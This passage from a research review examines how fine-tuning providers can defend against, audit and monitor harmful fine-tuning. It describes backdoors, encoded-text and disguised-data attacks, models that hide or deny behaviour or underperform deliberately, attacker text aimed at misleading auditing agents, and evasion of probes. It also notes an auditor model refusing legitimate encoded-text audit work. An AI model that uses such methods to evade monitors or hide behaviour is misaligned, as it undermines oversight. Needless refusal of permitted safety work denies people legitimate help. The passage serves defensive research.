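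On GSM8K, as the share of harmful data rose from zero to 25%, the harmful score rose from 2.1% to 27.9% after ordinary training but only from 1.0% to 1.3% with Antibody. Antibody's harmful scores on GSM8K were just as low for two newer models, Qwen-2-7B (0.6%) and Gemma-2-9B (0.9%). On film reviews, however, Gemma's harmful score was 11.3% with Antibody and only 4.1% with Booster and Lisa combined.

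Each part of the method lowered the harmful score on GSM8K. Flattening the slope cut it from 23.9% to 13.0%, adding the weights cut it to 4.4%, and adding the simulated harmful step cut it to 1.2%. The weights also reduced accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%, but the simulated harmful step brought it back up to 15.1%.

Preparing the model took 5.8 hours on one GPU, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training, but a provider does this only once per base model. The customer's fine-tuning job took 28 minutes instead of 16. This extra time recurs with every job, so it could matter more for a provider with thousands of customers.

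### Protecting internal signals

Two other methods add a penalty based on what happens inside the model. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works on attention heads, the parts of a model that set how much each token draws on the others. Many heads put a large share of their attention on one token, called an attention sink, regardless of its content. This is often the first token.

For each head $h$, Liu and colleagues measured the average attention on the sink when the model reads harmful answers, $\alpha_h(\text{harmful})$, and when it reads refusals, $\alpha_h(\text{refusal})$. They called the difference $d_h$. As they raised the harmful share of the data from zero to half, the number of heads with a positive $d_h$ grew from 553 to 580 in a model trained with Lisa. Surgery penalizes positive differences:

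$$\min_w\; f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max(0, d_h)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. A head with 0.62 on harmful answers and 0.60 on refusals adds 0.02 to the sum, while a head with 0.58 and 0.60 adds nothing. The shift from 553 to 580 is small, and it doesn't show that these heads cause the harm. The better evidence for the idea is that the penalty works. It lowered the harmful score of Llama3-8B from 27.6% to 8.9%, and the training took only about a quarter longer than usual.

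Lu and colleagues' own defence, Safety Anchor, protects the last step before the model chooses a token. At that point the model has condensed everything it has read into one vector, the final hidden state $h$, and it gives each possible next token $t$ the score $h\cdot w_t$, where $w_t$ is a fixed vector for that token. The provider chooses a few dangerous questions as anchors and stores the original model's final hidden state for each. During the customer's training, it minimizes

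$$L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h_\theta(x_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_k)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_k$ is one of the $K$ anchors, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the stored state and $h_\theta$ is the current one. Lu and colleagues normally used eight anchors, but even one cut the harmful score on film reviews from 67.8% to about 6%. This is probably because dangerous questions produce similar final states, so holding one in place also holds those near it. Applying the same penalty two layers before the last left the score at 56%, because the later layers could undo its effect.

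The results for the three methods look comparable, but each team trained its models differently. These are their figures for GSM8K with 1,000 examples:

| | Antibody | Surgery | Safety Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Harmful share of the data | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful score, ordinary training | 23.9% | 27.6% | 71.1% |
| Harmful score, Lisa | 5.9% | 14.8% | 40.4% |
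| Harmful score, the new method | 1.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 10.9% | 64.7% | 82.8% |
| Accuracy, the new method | 15.1% | 68.5% | 82.6% |

Lisa looks like a strong defence in the first column and a poor one in the third. Part of the reason may be how much the training in each test changed the model's weights. Antibody and Safety Anchor both used LoRA with the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), but LoRA usually multiplies its update by a scaling factor, and the settings imply a factor of 0.125 for Antibody and 1 for Safety Anchor. The same step would then move the weights eight times as far in the Safety Anchor tests. Antibody might do worse with Safety Anchor's settings.

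Tian and colleagues tested Safety Anchor and four other rival defenses under harsher conditions than Safety Anchor's own test, with entirely harmful data and a learning rate 20 times as high. The best of the five left the models complying with about 47% of harmful requests, so Safety Anchor did no better than that. It holds fixed the state from which the model generates its first token, which may not be enough if the model can start to refuse and then comply.

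### What happens when training continues

An attacker who can't defeat a defence in one epoch of training may defeat it in three. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences, including Vaccine and Booster, to four open-weight models. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, repeating this at three learning rates for a total of 72 runs. They measured harm by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the harmful request.

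The model ended more harmful than it was at release in all 72 runs. Harmfulness rose by 0.37 on average, but the increase ranged from 0.02 to 0.52, so a few defences held up fairly well. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The main exception was Zephyr-7B defended with VAA, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.07. But that model was already much less capable than the undefended version, scoring 43% against 66% on general knowledge and reasoning questions.

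Zloczower and colleagues assumed an attacker who holds the weights and can train for as long as they like. A fine-tuning customer can't do that if the provider limits the training. All six defences also act before release, whereas a provider can keep a defence active at every training step. The study left out Antibody's weighting for this reason and didn't test Lisa, Surgery or Safety Anchor, so its result doesn't show that these would fail in a fine-tuning API.

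The warning also applies to defences that only prepare the model, even when the provider sets the number of epochs. Nguyen and colleagues trained models defended by Booster on files of different sizes, keeping the harmful share at 20% and the number of epochs at 20. The harmful score was 1.6% with 500 examples and 44.5% with 2,500. A larger file means more training steps per epoch, so the provider has to limit the total number of steps, including those in later jobs if customers can fine-tune the same model again. Newer preparation methods, such as BECON in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), need the same test with larger files.

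Defences that stay active seem to last longer. Safety Anchor kept the harmful score low for 50 epochs, while the other defences in the same test passed 30% within ten. But a high learning rate can still overwhelm such a defence. At ten times their usual learning rates, Antibody's harmful score began to climb steeply and Surgery's rose from 8.9% to 23.3%, though Surgery's accuracy on the customer's task also fell to 6.2%.

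A provider can refuse to offer such high learning rates, but it can't set the rate very low, because honest customers need their models to learn. At a tenth of the usual rate, Surgery's harmful score was 1.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 19.4%. It makes sense to test a defence at the largest number of steps and the highest learning rate available to customers, and to measure harm and accuracy throughout the run.

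### Harmless-looking data and adaptive attackers

The main tests of Antibody, Surgery and Safety Anchor all used the same kind of attack, which mixed openly harmful requests and compliant replies into the data for an ordinary task. The teams took the harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection, or from datasets derived from it, and measured the harmful score mainly with BeaverTails questions. Nguyen and colleagues found that commonly used versions of this data share examples between safety training, attack and evaluation, so they built separate sets. They also tried 100 openly harmful examples from Qi and colleagues, and Antibody still gave those low scores. This is useful evidence about how Antibody handles unfamiliar data, but the test did not include disguised data.

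*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which combines Vaccine and Booster, starts from the problem that a provider may not recognize disguised examples. Antibody's weights don't solve this problem, because the incorrect car advice that caused emergent misalignment answers questions that no model would refuse and so would probably get full weight. Safety Anchor holds the model to its original response to openly dangerous questions, but a model could meet that condition perfectly and still answer dangerous questions that look harmless, as Davies and colleagues' models did.

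One result on hidden behavior is encouraging. Lu and colleagues tested Safety Anchor against a backdoor for harmful requests. With the trigger present, the harmful score was 65.7% after ordinary training and 4.7% with Safety Anchor. However, the requests themselves were still openly harmful, and the anchors should work best on such requests.

None of these main results comes from a test against an attacker who had studied the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) goes further and tests its method against attackers who change the training settings, the loss and the order of the data. In a fine-tuning API, the provider controls most of these and the attacker mainly controls the examples, so a red team testing these defences should concentrate on designing harmful training data.

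Antibody can't be used as is for reinforcement fine-tuning, because it compares the customer's reply with a refusal and reinforcement jobs don't train on fixed replies. Nguyen and colleagues leave reinforcement fine-tuning, preference training and images to future research.

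## Can a fine-tuned model be audited before the customer gets it?

A good time to audit a fine-tuned model is after training but before the customer can use it, when the provider has the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one. Egler and colleagues designed their auditing agent for this stage. Its best detection rate, 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, is too low to stop an attacker who can keep submitting jobs, but OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged almost nothing in the same datasets.

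### What the agent can do

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with no extra training. Its instructions mentioned no particular attacks. They asked it to investigate the job and give a risk score from 0 (no risk) to 10 (highly dangerous), with evidence. It could use up to six tools, in any order and as often as it liked:

- open the dataset, one example at a time
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model, which reads it in chunks of 100 examples and copies out anything suspicious
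- send the same prompt to the original and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers
- run a standard harm benchmark, the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' study
- run a customized version of that benchmark, with a chosen system prompt or with every request altered in some way
- write and run Python code, mostly to encode and decode text

Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 GPT models through OpenAI's API, eight with harmful data and five with harmless data. Two of the harmful jobs produced models that misbehave under a particular system prompt, and two produced models that answer harmful requests in encoded text. The other four harmful jobs tested a backdoor, a few bad examples among many harmless ones, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. The agent audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of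 harmless ones.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no examples in most of the harmful datasets. It flagged some in the dataset that mixed a few harmful examples with many harmless ones, but every example it flagged was harmless.

### Why the auditor needs the dataset

Most of the harmful models behaved well unless a request met some condition. The agent's reports show how much the condition affected their answers. The table gives the share of benchmark requests that five of the models answered harfully, first in the benchmark's usual form and then with the condition met.

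| Kind of harmful job | Standard benchmark | With the condition met |
|---|---|---|
| Particular system prompt (first job) | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| Particular system prompt (second job) | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| Few bad examples among many harmless ones | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| Backdoor | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Encoded text | 14.3% | 34.7% |

The five harmless models scored between 1.7% and 7.3% on the standard benchmark. Three of the harmful models above did no worse, so no threshold on that benchmark could have separated the harmful models from the harmless ones. The model trained on Alpaca even looked slightly more dangerous than the one with a backdoor.

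Without the dataset, an auditor would have to guess the condition. A string of eight lowercase letters, for example, would have about 209 billion possibilities. But the training data has to teach the model the condition, so the data usually contains clues. The agent could notice a recurring system prompt or an unfamiliar encoding, apply it to the benchmark requests and see whether the fine-tuned model's refusals disappeared. It could also send the same requests to the original model to check that fine-tuning had caused the change. In one audit, the agent worked out an encoding from a few examples and then used it to question both models.

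### What each tool added

| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, questioning and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Reading, questioning and customized benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
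| Reading, questioning and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Reading, questioning, customized benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was hardly better than chance, since flagging 1% of jobs at random would also catch about 1% of the harmful ones. Reading the data helped more than any other single tool. Adding the customized benchmark also helped a lot because it let the agent confirm its suspicions.

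The 56.2% figure depends heavily on the alarm threshold. With the threshold at 9, the alarm went off in 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models and one of the 100 audits of harmless ones. Raising it to 10 removes the false alarm but leaves only 10 of the 90 correct ones. At a 5% false positive rate, the four sets of tools that include reading, questioning and some form of benchmark all detect between 57% and 61%, so the choice between them matters less than it appears to in the 1% column. I'm inclined to start with reading, questioning and the customized benchmark, which still caught 45.3% with no false alarms.

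### Pooling ten audits

The agent's score for the same model could vary a lot between audits, partly because it sometimes fixated on the examples it happened to open. Egler and colleagues therefore tried running ten audits and giving the results to a lead auditor, another copy of the agent. The lead auditor read the ten final assessments, could open the full transcripts, and did some investigating of its own before giving the only score used.

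With reading and questioning as the only tools, pooling raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% at zero false positives, and from 20.3% to 50.7% at a 1% false positive rate. These results are nearly as good as those of a single audit with every tool, and they depend much less on the score of any one harmless model. Egler and colleagues didn't test pooling with the full set of tools, which would be the obvious next experiment. Pooling should also make resubmitting the same file less worthwhile, because the pooled score probably depends less on luck, but it can't correct a mistake that all ten audits make.

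A single audit with these two tools took about 24 turns and several minutes. It cost about $1, which added less than 1% to the cost of the average $120 job. Ten audits would add about 8%, plus the cost of the lead auditor's work. The benchmarks and the dataset summary cost extra, so the $1 figure doesn't apply to the 56.2% result.

Small jobs are harder to audit economically. For Qi and colleagues' ten-example job, even one basic audit would have cost over five times as much as the training. A provider could cover the cost of auditing with a minimum charge per job, which would have little effect on customers with large datasets.

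### Some false alarms are half right

The five harmless jobs included some difficult cases. In the sample reports that Egler and colleagues published, the job that used Alpaca scored 2, and the one that used HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpful replies, scored 3. A job that taught a model to use Kashmiri scored 4. The other two jobs, which taught a model to link proteins to diseases and to write insecure code for students learning about security, each scored 6.

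The protein model's score of 6 is understandable, because it analyzed proteins for their potential as weapons, which the original model refused to do, and named diseases with unwarranted confidence. The customer's data was harmless, but the model had become less safe. The Kashmiri model also tried to answer some dangerous questions in Kashmiri, although its answers were mostly gibberish.

If the agent finds damage but nothing suspicious in the data, the provider could offer to retrain the model with safety examples instead of closing the account. This would need one score for how dangerous the model is and another for signs that the customer intended harm, and Egler and colleagues' agent gave only the first.

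A single score also failed to separate some harmful jobs from these harmless ones. The subliminal learning job scored 6 in its sample report, the same as the protein job. The subliminal learning model answered 4.3% of benchmark requests harmfully, compared with 5.3% for the original, and some of the bad behavior in the report appeared in both models. The agent may have given a fairly high score partly for faults that fine-tuning hadn't caused. The model trained on insecure code scored 8, below the threshold of 9, even though the report described severe flaws in its code.

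Another problem, Egler and colleagues point out, is that an auditor that is good at breaking models can eventually get harmful answers from a harmless model too. Comparing each answer with the original model's helps, unless the customer's harmless data has weakened the fine-tuned model's refusals.

Five harmless jobs are too few to show how often real customers would get a false alarm. Auditing each one 20 times measures how consistent the agent is, but doesn't add new kinds of customer. If the agent would wrongly flag 45% of the kinds of harmless job that customers submit, a random sample of five would still include none of those kinds about 5% of the time. A provider could learn much more by running the agent on a few thousand past jobs from customers it trusts, without acting on the scores.

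### Newer auditors and attackers who expect them

The audit's success depends on which model runs it. When Egler and colleagues gave the reading and questioning tools to OpenAI's o3, its detection rate at 1% false positives was 16.6%, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, gave the harmless jobs suitably low scores but was poor at getting the harmful models to misbehave. The team avoided Claude Opus 4, a larger model, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with encoded text or questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A provider may need a version of its own model that doesn't refuse this work.

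More recent models are better at reading training data. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged the two system-prompt attacks from Egler and colleagues' test 98% to 100% of the time. But GPT-5-mini never flagged a newer attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged it only 8% of the time. These auditors judged only the data. An agent that could also question the fine-tuned model might have done better, but the data would have given it no clue about what to test.

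All the detection rates above may be lower for new attacks. Egler and colleagues took their eight attacks from published research, and nobody had designed those attacks to fool an auditing agent. The backdoored model got some of the highest scores, and they think this is because Claude's training data probably described such "sleeper agents". The agent wouldn't have that advantage against a new kind of attack.

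The auditor also has to read text that the attacker wrote, which could include material meant to distract or mislead it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. As a precaution, one agent could read the data and pass only a short list of suspicions to a second agent, which would test the models without seeing the customer's text. This would limit the attacker's influence on the second agent, but a misled first agent could still leave out an important suspicion.

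### Comparing the two models' internals

Several methods look for changes inside the model instead of relying on an agent to find the right question. Their results are often reported as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, most of which no provider would use. Egler and colleagues' agent had a higher AUROC with the data alone (0.849) than with all its tools (0.811), but its detection rate at 1% false positives was less than half as high with the data alone.

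Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares hidden states, the vectors of numbers a model computes partway through processing a text. The provider runs 10 to 30 prompts on the customer's subject through both models and, for each prompt $x$, subtracts the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the original model, then breaks this difference $\Delta h(x)$ into features, only a few of which are active at once. CANARY removes the features that mostly reflect writing style, puts the rest back together and measures the size of what is left:

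$$S(x) = \lVert \text{Dec}(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x))))\rVert^2$$

Enc and Dec are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and mask removes the style features. The provider raises an alarm if the average score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless fine-tuning. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, the false positive rate is below 2.5%.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical data and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the mixture. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the data was harmful. A comparison method based on the model's answers detected nothing until 7.5% of the data was harmful. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens didn't raise the score.

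These perfect results are probably due in part to the small test. The gap between harmful and harmless scores at 1% was 3.28 standard deviations. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal width, the alarm threshold would catch about 90% of the harmful cases, not the 100% that Parekh reports. CANARY also did worse on a different small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, with an AUROC of about 0.82. With low-rank updates, which many fine-tuning jobs use, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86.

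CANARY did much worse in a later test on larger models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, applied it to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and got average AUROCs of only 0.66 to 0.73. They used low-rank updates too, so the result is consistent with the weakness Parekh had already found.

Their own method, TRACE, needs only the weights and never runs the model. The provider first trains sets of reference models on purely harmful, purely safety-related and purely harmless data. It averages the weight changes from the harmful set to get $\mu_C$, and from the other two sets to get $\mu_N$. It then looks for the mixture of the two that comes closest to the change in the customer's model:

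$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

For example, if the best fit has $\gamma_C = 0.3$ and $\gamma_N = 0.9$, the score $s_H$ is 0.25. In the main tests, TRACE had average AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00. It also distinguished models trained to comply with harmful requests from models trained to refuse the same requests, so it wasn't simply detecting dangerous words. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough.

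But TRACE can only find changes that resemble its references. On backdoored models its AUROC was 0.232, which means it usually rated them as less harmful than the harmless ones. Adding backdoored reference models raised this to 0.721. The main tests also used openly harmful examples from public collections, which a fine-tuning provider could often catch by reading the training file. TRACE would be more useful to someone who downloads a model and can't see its training data.

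### Getting a model to describe what it learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report what fine-tuning had taught them. They first made nearly 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks or adding spelling mistakes when asked to correct them. They then trained one additional low-rank update, the introspection adapter $A$, to make every version describe its own behavior:

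$$\min_A \sum_i \sum_k -\log p\,(y_{ik} \mid x_{ik};\ \theta + \Delta_i + A)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model's weights and $\Delta_i$ is the change that produced version $i$. Each $x_{ik}$ is a question about the model's behavior, and $y_{ik}$ is the correct description. A second round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. To audit a new model, the provider adds the same adapter to it and asks similar questions. This requires access to the weights, which the provider has.

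The adapter was not trained on anything like encoded requests, but it still worked on models that answered them. Shenoy and colleagues made nine such models, asked each a set of questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense the answers into five guesses about the hidden behavior. One of the five guesses was right in 57.8% of the runs. The correct guesses described the lost refusals but not the encoding. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models that hide some behavior and deny it when questioned, an investigating agent allowed ten guesses succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

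A provider can't treat these figures as detection rates, because a harmless model would also produce five guesses, and some of them might sound alarming. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false positive rate because it tends to invent behaviors like those in its training. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the answers from two such models described underperforming, but so did 15.8% of the answers from models with other faults. The team had no harmless fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-weight model as a control.

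Training the adapter on more harmless models might reduce the false reports, but it would probably reduce the correct ones too. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless roles in the training, correct reports on one group of AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Asking narrower questions looks more promising. An adapter trained partly on yes-or-no questions was over 90% accurate at identifying whether a fine-tuned model had a described behavior. An auditing agent could look for suspicious behaviors in the data and then use such an adapter to check whether the model has them.

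The adapters might also help detect accidental damage. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public fine-tuned models, many of them unrelated to safety. They tested each model and its original on 1,523 safety questions, then trained adapters to report whether fine-tuning had made the model safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. The adapters worked to some extent on models and categories that weren't in their training. A design that handles the fine-tuning update separately from the original model's signals generally did better than the standard one. The adapters could give honest customers an early warning, but their reports wouldn't show whether a customer had weakened a model's refusals on purpose.

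### Finding a hidden bias from outputs alone

Sometimes the customer is the victim of someone else's bad data. For example, an attacker might want a company's model to mention a certain place whenever it writes poetry. This attack uses no trigger word, and a benchmark of dangerous requests would not detect it. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for such attacks that needs no weights or training data. It uses only the two models' answers and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, which many model APIs provide.

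The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. Both models read the same prompts from 141 tasks, with the same continuations, and the audit compares their next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ at each position:

$$D = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $D$ is zero if the two models agree and at most 0.69. If the original model gives a word a probability of 10%, the fine-tuned one gives it 50%, and one other word takes the rest in each case, $D$ is about 0.10. The audit averages $D$ over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

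Harmless fine-tuning changes these probabilities too, so the second stage examines the models' answers. It collects 90 answers from the fine-tuned model and 90 from the original on each of the three tasks. It raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original's.

Sun and colleagues trained 108 Llama and 108 Qwen models on 1,000 harmless examples plus 10 to 50 bad ones. The audit raised an alarm and named the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. It falsely flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the misses were attacks that hadn't worked well. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, the audit got 45 right.

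Comparing with the original model and keeping the list of tasks short both prevent many false alarms. Without the comparison, the second stage caught 107 of the 108 Llama models when given the right task, but it raised 96 false alarms in 430 checks of clean models. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because each extra task is another chance for some harmless phrase to recur.

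An attacker who knows how the audit works can try to vary the planted content. In 12 such attempts, the variation weakened every attack, and the audit caught the two that still succeeded. An earlier attempt that remained effective did evade the audit, because the audit's second stage looks for repeated wording rather than repeated meaning. A language model that judged the answers by meaning might catch such attacks.

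The audit also depends on having the attacked task on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. They assumed an auditor who can't see the training data, but a provider has the customer's file and could draw up the list from it, since the file has to contain examples of the attacked task.

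## Can a fine-tuned model be monitored while it is in use?

An attacker who gets a harmful fine-tuning job past the audits still has to use the model, and the provider sees every request and answer. Monitoring also takes less guesswork than auditing, because the attacker has to send the trigger or encoding that an auditor would have had to find.

The provider can check a request before the model answers, check the answer while the model is writing it, or review stored conversations later. Only the first two can keep harmful text from reaching the customer, but a later check can take longer and compare many conversations.

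### Who should judge the conversation?

The provider can have a separate language model read the traffic. The customer hasn't trained this model, so the fine-tuning doesn't affect its judgment. But it may not understand what the fine-tuned model has learned. If the customer's data taught an encoding, the separate model sees only the encoded text. This monitoring is also expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service.

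The fine-tuned model could judge its own conversations instead. It can read any encoding it has learned, but the customer's training data also affects its judgments. Training that makes a model answer harmful requests can also make it rate them as safe, and an attacker could aim for that. The model's verdict is therefore weak evidence when the training data was harmful.

A probe reads the fine-tuned model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. A linear probe takes the vector of activations $h$ at one layer and computes $z = w\cdot h+b$, where $w$ has one weight for each number in $h$ and $b$ is a constant. It then turns $z$ into a score between 0 and 1 with the same formula as a moderation classifier. In Llama 3.1 70B, $h$ contains 8,192 numbers, so one score takes about 8,192 multiplications, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model to process a token. Cunningham, Peng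 and colleagues tested linear probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, and the probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

The probe can use the information in the model's activations without prompting the model for a judgment. The customer cannot access the probe's weights $w$, but the customer's data does change the activations the probe reads.

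### One probe for many fine-tuned models

Youstra and colleagues (2025) compared these monitors in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, using a benchmark they called CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on each of the benchmark's datasets. Some datasets were harmless and covered everyday questions, school subjects and proteins. Seven others each taught the model to answer harmful requests in a different encoding.

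A probe trained on a single model's activations might learn that model's quirks. Youstra and colleagues therefore trained one probe on pooled activations from eight fine-tuned models, four with harmless training and four with different encodings. They used the 32nd of the model's 80 layers, though nearby layers worked about as well. They tested the probe on other harmless fine-tunes and on three encodings absent from its training data, two of them variants of encodings in the training set and the third from a new family. No combination of encoding and prompt appeared in both training and testing.

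| Monitor | Encoded harmful prompts caught, by encoding | Accuracy on models with harmless training, by dataset |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0% to 0.2% | 65.9% to 99.8% |
| Prompted frontier model | 45.8% to 100% | 83.0% to 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 86.0% to 99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

The frontier model, an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, was instructed to look for encoded messages and to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. It caught every message in the five encodings that visibly scramble the text, but missed many in the two that produce ordinary-looking sentences. A newer model might do better, but it would still have to detect that the text contained a hidden message.

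The probe did much worse on unfamiliar encodings when its training data included only plain text. Adding one family of encodings to that data improved it sharply, and adding more families brought a small further improvement. A provider could therefore build its own collection of harmful fine-tuned models and extend it whenever researchers or attackers find a new method.

### What CIFR didn't test

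The seven harmful models received only harmful prompts, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the probe could tell a harmful encoded request from a harmless one. The probe's training had the same gap, so the probe may partly have learned to recognize encoded text, or a model trained on encoded text, rather than harm itself. The protein datasets are some evidence against this, because they contain unusual text and the probe handled them almost perfectly. A provider with few honest customers who send encoded messages might also find it acceptable to flag every encoded conversation.

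The right-hand column of the table doesn't give false positive rates either. Youstra and colleagues tested the models trained on harmless data with both ordinary and openly harmful questions, and the accuracy figures appear to combine both sets of results. They describe the probe's false positive rates as "low to moderate".

They didn't test adaptive attackers, and they left for future work the kind of attack Davies and colleagues designed, in which the harm lies in a pattern across harmless-looking answers.

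The threat may also grow as models improve. Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to reason in the encodings, and the 70-billion-weight model couldn't produce harmful answers in two more secure encodings, which Youstra and colleagues dropped from the benchmark. More capable models may be able to do both.

### Why one direction may not be enough

A linear probe measures how far the activations point in one direction. Suppose each request's activations were just two numbers, near (0, 0) for harmless requests and near (3, 3) for harmful ones. A probe that used only the first number would separate them perfectly. If an attacker's training moved the harmful requests to (0, 3), that probe would miss all of them, but one that used the second number would still work.

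Youstra and colleagues looked for such spare directions by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations, training another on what was left, and repeating this 500 times. The first 100 probes separated harmful from harmless test prompts almost perfectly, and probes up to about the 300th still did better than chance.

A provider could run several probes on different directions or layers with little extra computation, though each would add false alarms. The large number of directions also makes it harder for an attacker to hide the harm from all of them. An attacker who holds a model's weights could train it to lower a known probe's score. A fine-tuning customer can't do this directly, because the provider controls the loss and needn't reveal the scores. The customer can only change the data and see which conversations the provider blocks. Nobody seems to have measured how well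 an attacker could evade the probes this way.

### Probes in commercial services

Google and Anthropic have both tested probes on the standard models in their own services. Their results show how well probes work at scale, but not whether they keep working after a customer fine-tunes the model. CIFR is evidence that probes can keep working after fine-tuning.

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. Long inputs caused the most trouble at first. A simple linear probe missed 99% of short harmful requests inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code, because it averages its score over all the tokens and a short request hardly changes the average. The version they selected for further tests, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, missed 3%.

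That probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to act as a monitor. Gemini did better on harder cases, missing 14% of attacks that developed over several turns and 21% of attacks that another model had disguised, compared with 26% and 42% for the probe.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the two in a cascade. The system allows a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold $\tau_1$, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold $\tau_2$, and otherwise lets Gemini decide. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, Gemini would read a request that scored 0.4 but not one that scored 0.02. Consulting Gemini 8% of the time gave a lower overall error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues also say that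 their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that reduces false alarms further. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe's score with a separate classifier's. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. It used less than a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's most thorough single classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no red-teamer found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions about weapons.

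Red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often when one classifier read each request and answer together as when separate classifiers judged them. Encoded text or code words that look harmless in an answer can make sense when read with the request. For a fine-tuned model, the training file could provide further context.

A cascade could work badly on a fine-tuned model if a text monitor can overrule the probe. On one CIFR encoding, the probe caught every harmful prompt and the frontier model caught 46%. If the frontier model reviewed all the probe's alarms, it would dismiss more than half of the correct ones. A provider can avoid this by treating a high probe score as final, or by giving the reviewer the customer's training file and the pre-release audit report.

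### A newer test, and the time it takes

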